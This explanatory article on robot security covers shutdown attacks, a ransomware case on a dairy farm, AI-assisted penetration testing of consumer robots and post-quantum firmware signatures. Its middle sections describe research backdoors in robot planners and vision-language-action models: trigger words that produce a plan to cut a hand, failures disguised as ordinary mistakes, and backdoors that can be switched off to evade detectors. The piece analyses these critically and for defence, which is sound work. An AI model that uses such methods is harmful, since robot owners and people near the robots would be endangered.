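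Researchers have also studied the security of window-cleaning robots, many of which hold on to the glass by suction. Such a robot can safely stop moving, but it falls if its pump stops too. It needs a battery for power cuts and a safety line in case the battery runs out. Cleaning drains the battery, so in a power cut the robot should return to where its owner can reach it while it still has power. It should be able to do all of this without a network connection.

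If a robot always stops when it loses its connection, anyone with a jammer can stop it. If it always keeps running, jamming achieves less, but the owner can no longer stop a hijacked robot by cutting off its network. A local off switch that works without a network solves much of this problem for a robot vacuum, but it helps less with a robot the owner can't easily reach, such as a robot dog on the far side of a door.

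Outsiders can sometimes stop a robot with something even simpler than a jammer. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need access to the software, because the cars stayed put when they detected the unexpected object.

### How many malicious shutdowns are on record

Outside of war, where armies routinely jam each other's drones, there seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider hacking into a robot and shutting down the machine itself. Nobody appears to publish a count, and companies have little reason to announce such an attack. In 2019, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues knew of no malicious software aimed at robots except demonstrations, but in preliminary results from their company's survey, 9% of robot users had witnessed some kind of cyberattack.

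The closest case happened on a Swiss dairy farm in November 2023. Ransomware encrypted the data on a computer connected to Vital Bircher's milking robot, and the attackers demanded about $10,000. According to NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case*, parts of the milking system could continue to work, and the incident is sometimes wrongly described as hackers taking control of the robot. Bircher lost the information the system collected about his animals. heise online's *Switzerland* reports that he therefore noticed too late that a calf had died in the womb, and the cow had to be put down as well. He refused to pay, and the attack cost him about 6,000 francs, including a new computer, according to Paganini. The Swiss Farmers' Union knew of other attacks on milking robots but did not consider them widespread.

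The count of real attacks is zero if the attacker must have stopped the robot itself, and at least one if disabling the computer behind it is enough. The Vision 60, Akerbeltz and TUG cases are researchers' findings and demonstrations. A power cut stalled the taxis in San Francisco, and nothing published about Wuhan points to an attack. Real attackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024, but they used the robots to harass the owners instead of disabling the machines. CNews' *Хакеры дважды парализовали работу крупного российского производителя роботов* (2025) reports that hackers twice paralysed the office systems of the Russian robot maker Promobot in 2025, but there is no sign that they reached its customers' robots.

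The low count is weak evidence that robots are hard to disable, because attackers have already disabled other connected machines. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) describes a series of attacks on refrigeration systems. At an Israeli food plant in May 2026, engineers found broken compressors and spoiled food, and production stopped for over a week while they waited for parts. On 12 October, attackers defrosted refrigerators in 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets in France and nearly 100 shops of a second chain.

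## Hidden triggers in a robot's AI model

The flaws in the earlier cases were mistakes that a more thorough laboratory might have found. A backdoor in an AI model is deliberate, and whoever plants it wants the robot to pass its tests. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so the robot can pass without anyone faking the results.

The cases below are all researchers' demonstrations, most of them in simulation, and none of the papers reports a real attack on a robot.

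### From a request to a movement

A language-model planner turns a request into a list of steps. If someone asks for a sliced apple, it might write: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife, cut the apple. Other software then works out how to move the arm for each step. A person or a program can read the list before the robot starts.

A vision-language-action model skips the list and produces a movement directly from a camera image and an instruction. For the arms in *BadVLA* (2025), each movement consists of seven numbers: three shift the hand, three rotate it, and one controls the gripper. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Nobody can tell from the seven numbers whether the arm is reaching for the apple or for someone's hand.

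Many robot makers start with a model that someone else trained. They adapt it with demonstrations of their robot's tasks, or pay a company with more computing power to do so. A third party could plant a backdoor in the original weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), in the demonstrations or during the training. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can also add instructions that the customer never sees.

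### MuTRAP: the apple and the model hand

MuTRAP is an attack on language-model planners that computer scientists at Binghamton University in New York State presented at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sends its requests to a general language model on a central server. With each request, the robot sends a "soft prompt", a small set of numbers trained to adapt the model to a particular setting, such as a kitchen. The attacker can't change the central model or the robot's hardware, but either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to its training. Inspecting the central model would therefore not reveal the attack.

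The researchers tried this on seven openly available language models, using two trigger words for each. The attack success rate was 97.3% to 100% when the request contained a trigger. The planners' "clean data accuracy", measured on requests without a trigger, was 99.4% to 100%.

The attack rate gives partial credit, so a plan that finds and grabs a knife but doesn't cut anyone still counts as two thirds of a success. Clean data accuracy measures only whether a plan avoids harmful steps, not whether it does what the user asked. The researchers therefore also had five of the models plan six household tasks and ran the plans in a simulator. On average, the backdoored planners completed between 44.5% and 70.7% of the tasks, and each did slightly better than the same model without a backdoor. A buyer who compared the averages would have had no reason to be suspicious. But planners that fail this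 often are far from being a product that a laboratory would certify.

For the physical demonstration, the team mounted a UR5e arm from Universal Robots on a wheeled base and gave it a toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word after the request. The planner generated the usual steps up to grabbing the knife, followed by an instruction to cut the hand. The arm's safety board would not necessarily prevent the cut, because it can't detect what is under the knife.

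The team's web page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows one malicious and one benign run on the real robot. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but the paper gives no success rate for the physical version. The headline of DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) goes beyond what the experiment showed.

### A second model that checks the plan

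The Binghamton group also designed a defence in which a second language model judges whether a plan is malicious. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. In the simplest, the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the full version, it ignores irrelevant objects and checks one step at a time, tracking how each step has changed the room. This should help with harm spread over several innocent-looking steps, such as putting someone's medicine in a box and later throwing the box away.

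The researchers took 750 harmless household plans and created malicious versions by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour. They then tested six language models as judges. In the simplest version, at least 90% of each model's alarms were correct, but the share of malicious plans they caught ranged from 51% for Phi-4 to 96% for Grok-3-mini. Checking step by step helped the weaker judges catch more, but with the stronger ones it mainly produced false alarms. Grok-3-mini caught no more malicious plans than before, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. Some judges flagged the robot just for approaching a rubbish bin.

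Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls the defence "reasonably accurate" in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*. That is fair for the best combinations. However, the researchers tested PROTEA on plans they had written for the test, not on the output of their own backdoored planner, so the two papers don't show that it stops MuTRAP. It probably would stop the plan to cut a hand, which is at least as blatant as the harmful plans in the test. The judges were small or fairly old models, and a current one might do better. But any such judge can only check a plan it can read, and a vision-language-action model doesn't produce one.

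### What BadVLA's success rates measure

*BadVLA* planted a backdoor in OpenVLA, a freely available vision-language-action model, and tested it on four sets of simulated tasks. The trigger was either a block of pixels in the camera image, a red mug, or a red stick. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored model completed at least 95% of its tasks if the trigger was the block or the mug, and at least 93.3% if it was the stick. When the trigger was in view, the model completed no tasks in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task set, and 5% of tasks in the other two.

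The paper combines these results into an attack success rate, which came to between 91.5% and 100%:

attack success = (1 − A/B) × (C/D), with a maximum of 100%

A and B are the task success rates of the backdoored and the original model when the trigger is in view. C and D are their success rates when it isn't. With the pixel block as the trigger, on the longest tasks, A was 0%, B was 96.7%, C was 95.0% and D was 96.7%. The first bracket is therefore 1, the second is 0.982, and the attack success rate is 98.2%. The missing 1.8% reflects the backdoor making the robot slightly worse at its normal work, since the robot failed every task with the trigger in view.

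Including B matters because an unexpected object might confuse any robot. The original model still completed 93% to 97% of its tasks with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures.

"Success" here means only that the robot fails its task. BadVLA trains the model's image-processing part to represent any picture containing the trigger in an unusual way. It then trains the other parts only on pictures without the trigger, so they never learn to handle that representation, and the arm moves more or less at random when the trigger appears.

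With backdoors too, making a robot do what the attacker wants is harder than stopping it from working. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested BadVLA on three models and confirmed that it made at least 93% of tasks fail. They then built a backdoor meant to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, such as picking up a different object and throwing it away. This worked 58.4% of the time on average in simulation, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the model and tasks, and 50% of the time on a real arm.

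### Choosing how and when the robot fails

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a robot's failures look like ordinary mistakes. The owner is therefore less likely to become suspicious than if the robot failed whenever it saw a red mug. The backdoor has four triggers, which are inconspicuous phrases at the start of a request, such as "Based on the task description". Each causes a different mistake: closing the gripper too early, grasping beside the object, letting go too early or putting the object down in the wrong place.

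The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened or closed near the point they had chosen. They ran 30 trials per condition on a real robot arm doing a small task, moving an eggplant or a cup. With the trigger present, the robot made the chosen mistake in 93.3% to 100% of trials. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 93.3% of the eggplant trials and all the cup trials. A model without the backdoor succeeded in 96.7% and 100%, a difference of one eggplant trial.

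The backdoor was less well hidden in some simulations. On the longest tasks, one model's normal success rate fell from 96.0% to 87.2%. A developer with a clean copy of the model could notice the difference, but the buyer of a finished robot has no clean copy for comparison. If the robot occasionally drops a cup, a technician will probably suspect a worn gripper or a badly adjusted camera.

An attacker who uses trigger words also has to get them into a request. *FlowHijack* (2026) notes that this is hard to do unnoticed, and instead uses objects in the room as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. TrapVLA's triggers are everyday phrases, which the owner might say by chance. The attacker then doesn't have to get the phrase into a request, but can't choose when the attack happens, and a tester might say the phrase too.

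In *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the robot's own recent movements. A customer rents a language-model controller from a developer who has added a hidden rule to its instructions. The rule makes the robot stop after a certain sequence of three moves. The developer doesn't change the model's weights or training data. Unlike in prompt injection, the malicious instruction was written by the developer.

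The researchers simulated three models of Unitree robot dog that had to find their way out of a room. Across all combinations of robot, room and language model, the attack worked in 269 of 270 trials. In the remaining trial, the robot had left the room before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 trials. The paper gives no results for a controller without the hidden rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule made the robots worse at escaping.

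It also doesn't show how often the trigger would occur in practice, because the researchers inserted the three moves into the robot's history by hand. To stop the robot at a particular moment, an attacker would have to get it to make those moves, perhaps by blocking its path. Anyone who can read the instructions can easily find the backdoor. The customer can't read them, but the company that hosts the model can, and the researchers suggest that it should scan instructions for such rules. They also suggest regularly clearing the robot's history, though they have not tested either defence.

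### What 10,000 tests can miss

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million possible test scenes, and a laboratory picks 10,000 scenes at random. The chance that all of them miss the trigger is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%. The laboratory would need roughly 693,000 scenes for an even chance of including the trigger at least once, and roughly 3 million for a 95% chance.

Passing all 10,000 tests is still good evidence that the robot will rarely fail by accident. The laboratory can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary scenes. A scene too rare to come up in the tests should be just as rare in use, unless an attacker creates it on purpose by putting the trigger on the table.

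Real triggers may be easier to find than a one-in-a-million trigger. If the trigger is a red mug, a laboratory testing a kitchen robot will sooner or later show it one. Some backdoors also respond to the wrong trigger. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave one planner ten triggers taken from earlier research or picked at random, other words set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%. Even then, if each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance, a tester who added 100 different nonsense words to requests would have a 92% chance of setting off the attack at least once. A laboratory that looks for backdoors can therefore find them much more often than one that tests only ordinary requests.

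In theory, however, a backdoor can be hidden so well that no amount of testing would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about this. Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

One result shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model of the kind studied. Testers who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor is triggered only by an input that contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to trigger it.

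The other result is stronger but covers fewer models. For certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, a tester can't detect the backdoor even with the complete model and its training data. The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

The theorem means that a laboratory that only observes a model's behaviour can't guarantee, in general, that the model has no backdoor, however many tests it runs. But neither result shows that backdoors in robots are undetectable. The theorem is about supervised learning, mainly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The result for testers who can see inside the model doesn't cover the large networks that control robots. A signature is an exact pattern of numbers, which a camera might well garble when the light changes. MuTRAP, BadVLA and TrapVLA don't use signatures. They teach the model to associate a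 trigger with a behaviour, which may leave traces. The title of a recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), draws the same distinction. Goldwasser and other colleagues have also worked on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

### Does the attacker have to be an insider?

The main objection to this research is that an attacker needs access to the robot's supply chain to plant a backdoor in the model, its training data or its instructions. A stranger who finds a flaw like DJI's doesn't need that access and can reach thousands of robots from a laptop.

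Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, replies in Gadget that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party. He says an attacker only needs to know the application and the model's design. But in his own paper, the attacker also supplies the training data or has access to the training. Rakin is right, though, that a robot maker may give an outside company this access.

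An attacker may need to control only a small share of the data. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, needed 1%. The 1% method, however, also changes how the model is trained, so someone who only contributes a few demonstrations to a shared collection could not use all of it. *BadVLA* tried two simpler ways of poisoning the model for comparison, but the robot then failed every task even without the trigger, which any test would have revealed.

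An outsider could also break in and replace the robot's AI models, as Laflamme warned about the Unitree G1. Such intruders already control the robot and don't need a backdoor to misuse it, but a backdoored model could remain on the robot after an update closed the security hole they used.

For most criminals, using a stolen login or an unprotected network service is much less work than planting a backdoor. A backdoor makes more sense for a dishonest supplier or an intelligence agency that wants to affect many robots, can wait for months and needs the result to look like an accident. The owner of a robot vacuum therefore doesn't need to worry much about backdoors, but an army or a hospital has more reason to.

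These buyers can ask where the weights and demonstrations came from and who trained the model. A digital signature on it helps against later tampering, but doesn't show that the supplier was honest. Retraining the model on trustworthy data may not remove a backdoor, since BadVLA's survived further training.

### Catching a backdoor in action

Tests before the sale can miss a backdoor, but the robot can also check for one while it works. *TMT* (2026), a paper from October, presents a detector that monitors a vision-language-action model internally. The detector uses runs without a trigger to learn what the model's internal representation of a scene normally looks like and how it changes from one layer of the network to the next. It raises an alarm if either is abnormal.

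The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, using three kinds of backdoor. With the BadVLA backdoor, the detector caught every triggered run and gave false alarms in 0.57% of normal runs. With GoBA, which makes the robot pursue a different goal when it sees a certain object, the detector caught 83.43% of triggered runs and gave false alarms in 8.57% of normal runs. With DropVLA, which makes the gripper open, it caught 73.6% of triggered runs and gave no false alarms.

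TMT is a large improvement on the ten other detectors in the comparison. One of them, TrustVLA, matched TMT against BadVLA, but with GoBA it caught only 18% of the triggered runs and gave false alarms in about half of the normal ones. GoBA is harder to catch because each of the robot's movements looks reasonable and only the goal is wrong.

TMT still doesn't work well enough to rely on. At the false alarm rate for GoBA, a robot that does 200 jobs a day would stop for no reason about 17 times a day. It also missed more than a quarter of the DropVLA attacks. When it caught one, the alarm came on average almost six decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

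The DropVLA figure also depends on TMT having caught the backdoor before. TMT chooses which layers to watch after it has confirmed an attack during a familiar task. Without this step, it caught only 15.2% of the DropVLA attacks on unfamiliar tasks. The first attack on a new robot might therefore be the hardest to catch.

On a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA attack without a false alarm, but the test covered only two tasks, and a much simpler detector did equally well. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also removed the backdoors by retraining the model to act the same way with and without the trigger. This raised its success rate with the trigger in view from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The retraining required showing the model the trigger, which an owner who only suspects a backdoor wouldn't know.

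TMT needs access to the model's internals and to runs known to be clean. A robot maker may have both, but a customer who rents a controller over the internet, as in *Silent Sabotage*, can't see inside the model.

Attackers are also adapting to detectors. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (November 2026) describes backdoors that can be kept inactive, even when the physical trigger is present, by including certain words in the instruction. Two of these designs worked in 63% to 71% of attempts and did not affect the robot's normal performance. They cut the detection rate of Isolation Forest, a general method for spotting unusual data, from 96–98% to 1–18%. Unlike TMT, Isolation Forest doesn't examine the model's layers, so TMT might be better at detecting these backdoors.

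## Why flaws survive testing, and AI systems that find them

A laboratory can miss ordinary mistakes as well as deliberately hidden backdoors. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained statistically why a lone attacker so often finds a flaw that a much larger team missed.

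### How a lone attacker beats a large team of testers

Anderson imagined a version of Windows with 1 million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. An attacker, Paddy, can test for 1,000 hours a year, and a defender, Brian, for 10 million. Paddy finds about one bug in the first year. Brian finds thousands, but they protect the system only if Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson put the chance of that at 10%, but his own figures give about 1%, which makes his argument stronger.

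Suppose a robot's software has 10,000 flaws, and finding any particular one takes 10 million hours of testing on average. A tester who spends 1 million hours, roughly a year's work for 550 people, has a 9.5% chance of finding each flaw. (The chance is slightly below 10% because the tester will come across some flaws more than once.) The tester finds and repairs about 950 flaws, and about 9,050 remain.

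An attacker now spends 1,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, looking for flaws. The chance of finding any particular flaw in that time is 1 in 10,000. But with 9,050 flaws left, the attacker has about a 60% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough. Laflamme spent about three months on the Unitree G1 and found two ways in.

The general formula has two steps:

flaws left = N × e^(−T/M)

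attacker's chance = 1 − e^(−flaws left × A/M)

N is the number of flaws at the start, M is the average hours needed to find a particular flaw, T and A are the hours the tester and the attacker spend, and e is about 2.718. In the example, 9,048 flaws are left, A/M is 0.0001, and the attacker's chance is 1 − e^(−0.905), or 59.5%.

If both sides put in ten times as many hours, the tester finds 63% of the flaws, but the attacker's chance rises to about 97%. That is its peak, and it then falls as the tester starts to run out of flaws to find. It doesn't get back down to 60% until both sides work about 37 times their original hours. At 100 times, the tester has probably found every flaw, and the attacker's chance is below 1%.

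Testing eventually succeeds if the tester puts in 100 million hours, fixes every flaw found and adds no new ones in the meantime, but no robot maker comes close to meeting those conditions.

### When some flaws are much easier to find

Some real flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 flaws are easy, taking 100,000 hours each on average, and the other 9,900 are very hard, taking 1 billion hours each. At first, a tester finds flaws about as quickly as in the first example, but the attacker's chances are very different.

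| Hours on both sides | Attacker's chance if all flaws are equally hard to find | Attacker's chance with 100 easy and 9,900 hard flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 1% |
| 10 times as many | 97% | 9% |
| 100 times as many | below 1% | 59% |

With the original hours, the tester finds only about 110 flaws instead of 950, yet the robot is much safer because those 110 almost certainly include all the easy ones. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how secure the product is. But if both sides then work harder, the attacker benefits, because the tester has found few of the hard flaws. A modest security test can protect a robot well against a casual attacker but poorly against an intelligence agency.

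Both examples assume that the attacker searches in much the same way as the tester. An attacker with a new idea or a different tool may easily find a flaw that was very hard for the tester to find, and no amount of the same testing would prevent this.

One of three ways out that Anderson considered is that perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security. In the first example, this cuts the attacker's chance from 60% to about 1%, but 100 attackers working together would restore it. He suggested that Paddy, the attacker, could recruit volunteers or trade information with others.

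A single repair may also remove a whole class of flaws. For instance, if DJI's message broker checks every request against a list of who owns which robot, programmers don't have to remember to add that check in each place. Finally, designers can make the critical part so small that testers can find all its flaws. The separate safety board in Universal Robots' arms partly follows this approach. If a program is small enough, engineers can also replace some of the testing with mathematical proof.

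### An AI tool against three consumer robots

Paddy no longer needs volunteers if he can run 100 copies of an AI program. In a March 2026 study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, including Laflamme, used Alias Robotics' hacking tool, Cybersecurity AI, against a Hookii lawnmower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk).

The researchers gave the tool only the name of each product. It searched for network services and radio links, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, exploited those weaknesses to confirm them. Human operators guided the work and intervened when a test reached a maker's cloud service. The study lists 38 vulnerabilities: nine in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers scored the severity themselves and rated 30 of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

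The work took about seven hours, or about three if three copies of the tool ran at once. The researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, but they acknowledge that the times are approximate and that this was not a controlled comparison. They also claim in their summary that such work used to take months, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours. A separate human team also examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

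A nearly fivefold saving is still large. If the attacker in the first example gets five times as much done per hour and the tester gains nothing, the attacker's chance rises from 60% to 99%. It falls to 45% if only the tester gains, and rises to 95% if both gain equally. Giving both the same tool would therefore help the attacker, at least until testers have found most of the flaws.

The study's bolder claim is that anyone with such a tool can now break into robots. It did not test this, because security researchers operated the tool. Azdoufal's access to thousands of DJI vacuums is better evidence, since he gained it by accident with an AI coding tool.

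### What the researchers confirmed

The lawnmower study produced the strongest result. Every Hookii mower contained the same login for the maker's message server, and the server's administration page still had its default password. With this access, the tool listed 267 connected mowers and, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, could send commands to any of them. They do not report moving a stranger's mower. As with the Shark vacuums, the figure is the number of robots within reach and does not show that anyone hijacked them.

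The researchers also confirmed that the window cleaner obeyed 16 kinds of command, including motor commands and a factory reset, from any Bluetooth device without authentication. An attacker up to about 70 metres away might be able to switch off the suction and make the robot fall, but that range comes from the radio module's data sheet, and the study describes no test on a window.

Any Bluetooth device in range could also connect to the exoskeleton and send it commands. One of the most worrying findings was a number-handling error that might reverse the motors' settings, but the researchers found it only by reading the app's code and did not produce a working attack with it. They did get into the maker's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails, and retrieved the 20 most recent.

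The study marks two findings as unconfirmed and a third as having happened only once. A fourth, that the window cleaner's debugging port is unlocked, is inferred from the chip's usual settings.

The total of 38 also includes entries that a stricter count would leave out or merge. Two of the entries concern compliance with data protection law, and the researchers gave them no severity score. Another is that the maker had not scrambled its app's code to make it harder to read. The lawnmower's unencrypted messages appear twice, once as a flaw in the connection and once as a flaw in what the robot sends over it. IOActive (2026) says its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots in 2017, about four per robot. The AI-assisted study lists almost 13 per robot, but some of that difference may come from how the two teams counted.

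Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these results, as it did in its audit of the Unitree G1. It develops both the hacking tool and a defensive product called Robot Immune System. A European grant for a project named after that product paid for part of the research, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that makers should run AI-assisted tests and that robots need AI-based defences. The missing logins and shared passwords are serious whoever reports them, but the company's interest is a reason to be more sceptical of the claims about speed and about how little the humans contributed.

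None of this shows that AI can defeat a well-tested robot. The researchers write that the flaws were unsophisticated and reflected a lack of attention to security. Even a short test by the makers would have found them.

### What a database of robot flaws can measure

The Robotic Hacking Community's database covers drones and AI software as well as robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group had assessed 1,134 records by its launch on 2 December 2026, with data up to 16 November. Fewer than a quarter of these records (255) are specific to robots.

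About two thirds of the robot records (167) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in or getting the owner to do anything. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks. Half of the robot flaws have no confirmed fix, but some may already be fixed, because a maker can repair its cloud service without telling the people who maintain a database.

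These numbers don't measure how often people attack robots. Each record describes one flaw, regardless of how many robots the maker sold or how many people, if any, have exploited it. Some vulnerability catalogues therefore record attacks separately. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup*, for example, has one label for flaws seen in use and another for flaws with a published demonstration.

The count also depends heavily on who is looking and what they include. An earlier database, announced in Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, started with more than 280 flaws, more than the number of robot-specific records in the new one. Robots have hardly become more secure since then, but the older database also included weaknesses that fell short of being vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the security company VicOne, which helped to build the new database, said it had tracked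 just over 20 public incidents and disclosures involving robots and similar AI systems in 18 months. That figure includes both attacks and researchers' announcements.

Some known flaws never enter a catalogue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for their 38 findings because they believe the system does little to get products repaired. That makes the flaws harder for owners to learn about and for others to count. Attackers have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Anderson gives the example of an intelligence agency that finds a way into Windows and can either report it to protect its own citizens or keep using it against foreigners. The flaws that matter most to a serious attacker may therefore be the least likely to appear in a public database.

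VicOne's researchers organise the Robotic Hacking Village, the group's event for robot hackers, and the company sells security testing to robot makers, so a high count is good for its business. That doesn't make the records wrong, and a maker can use them to check its own products for the same mistakes. But a rise from 255 to 500 records next year could just as easily come from more researchers with better AI tools as from worse robots.

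### Developers can use the same tools

Robot makers can run these AI tools too, and they have advantages over outsiders. They can test a robot before any customer has one, and one repair can protect every unit. They also have the source code, while the tool in the Alias Robotics study started with little more than a product name.

There is good evidence from 2026 that AI can find flaws that older automated tools miss. Many of those tools feed a program unusual inputs and wait for it to crash. They are less useful against logic bugs, where the program does the wrong thing without crashing. For example, a cloud service might give one customer access to another customer's robot.

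Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises results that Anthropic published on 2 December about logic bugs found by its Claude models. When researchers gave Claude a body of code without hints, it found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. It also found new ones, including more than a hundred in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small add-on programs are safe to run. Many robots run Linux, so their makers may benefit from fixes to these bugs without doing their own testing. Claude also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra's developers have since patched it.

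Claude missed ten of the 21 old bugs, so a clean AI review doesn't prove that the code is free of flaws. The results also come from software rather than complete robots, so a maker would still need to test how the robot, the app and the cloud service work together.

Simulation can also help show what a robot would do after an attack. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers load their robot into a simulator and try attacks such as manipulated camera images. They can see whether the robot abandons its task or leaves its permitted area, and repeat the test after each change to the software.

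VicOne based the scenarios partly on a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. Sixteen teams attacked simulated robots, and at least one team solved nearly every core challenge. But the simulator can only test scenarios someone has added to it, and the free version also advertises a broader product that VicOne sells.

Finding flaws faster doesn't help if nobody repairs them. In the first example, 100 times as much effort on both sides brought the attacker's chance of finding a flaw below 1% because the tester repaired every flaw it found. If the tester had repaired only half, about 5,000 would remain, and the attacker would almost certainly find one. AI makes this problem worse by producing more reports for the same number of engineers to handle. Anderson foresaw something similar in 2001, when he joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company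 would start ignoring them.

Some makers don't want reports of security flaws. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contacted the three companies in their study, Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing reports or research from outsiders. A few hours of AI testing would cost very little compared with developing an exoskeleton, so cost is a weak reason to skip it.

Incentives are a more likely explanation. Anderson argues that security suffers when whoever could protect a system is not harmed when it fails. Where being first to market matters, a company can rationally ship an insecure product and fix it later. He sees the same problem in certification. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the organisation relying on a product evaluated it, but under Common Criteria the seller pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate it. The seller will still be paying the laboratory if the tests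 include AI tools.

### A certificate can outlast its encryption

A robot can become less secure even if its software stays the same and nobody finds a mistake in it. For example, the digital signature on an update protects a robot only as long as nobody can calculate the maker's secret key from the public key the robot uses to check the signature.

A laboratory may correctly certify that a robot accepts only signed updates. If new mathematics or a new kind of computer later makes it possible to forge the signature, an attacker can give the robot malicious firmware that it will accept as genuine, even though the laboratory's original finding was accurate.

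On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned about this kind of ageing. It urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the algorithms behind firmware signatures "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". The same applies to a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that a device uses to check the rest of its software. Buyers who don't ask for quantum-resistant protection now may have to replace the hardware later.

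The warning is easy to exaggerate. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened the older algorithms it wants removed. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA, in its own announcement, called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but lies mostly in the future.

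The replacements may also become vulnerable over time. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US government's post-quantum standards. Experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either one, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and the NSA still recommends the standards. It is unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind.

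A robot that can change its cryptographic algorithms is therefore a safer purchase than one that depends permanently on today's best choice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) makes the same point about the government's systems. Engineers call the ability to change algorithms cryptographic agility. It requires a secure way to replace the key and the checking method, as well as spare memory and processing power, because a future algorithm may need more of both. A laboratory could record which algorithms a robot uses and whether its maker can replace them, which would give a buyer more information than a statement that its updates are "signed".

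Some robots on sale now may still be working when the deadlines arrive. Matishak and Martin report that an American executive order from June 2026 gives government agencies until 2035 to finish the change, but requires quantum-resistant signatures on their most important systems by 2031. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA's advice covers military, intelligence and other classified systems, which might include an army's robot dog but don't include a household vacuum.

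Protecting encrypted recordings is in one respect more urgent than protecting signatures. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If someone has stored a robot's encrypted video of a home or a military base, replacing the algorithm will not protect that copy. A forged signature only works on a robot that still accepts the old algorithm, so the maker can prevent the attack by replacing the algorithm in time.

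Most of the robots in these cases have more immediate problems than weakening encryption. Azdoufal read other people's data without breaking DJI's encryption. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner in the Alias Robotics study did not check signatures on their firmware, so an attacker did not need to forge one.

The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems that they can't repair immediately. With a robot vacuum, that means taking it off the Wi-Fi. The Hookii lawnmower would be harder to isolate, because it also has its own mobile data connection, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for the owner to switch that connection off.

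## Aircraft with mathematically proved software: the HACMS programme

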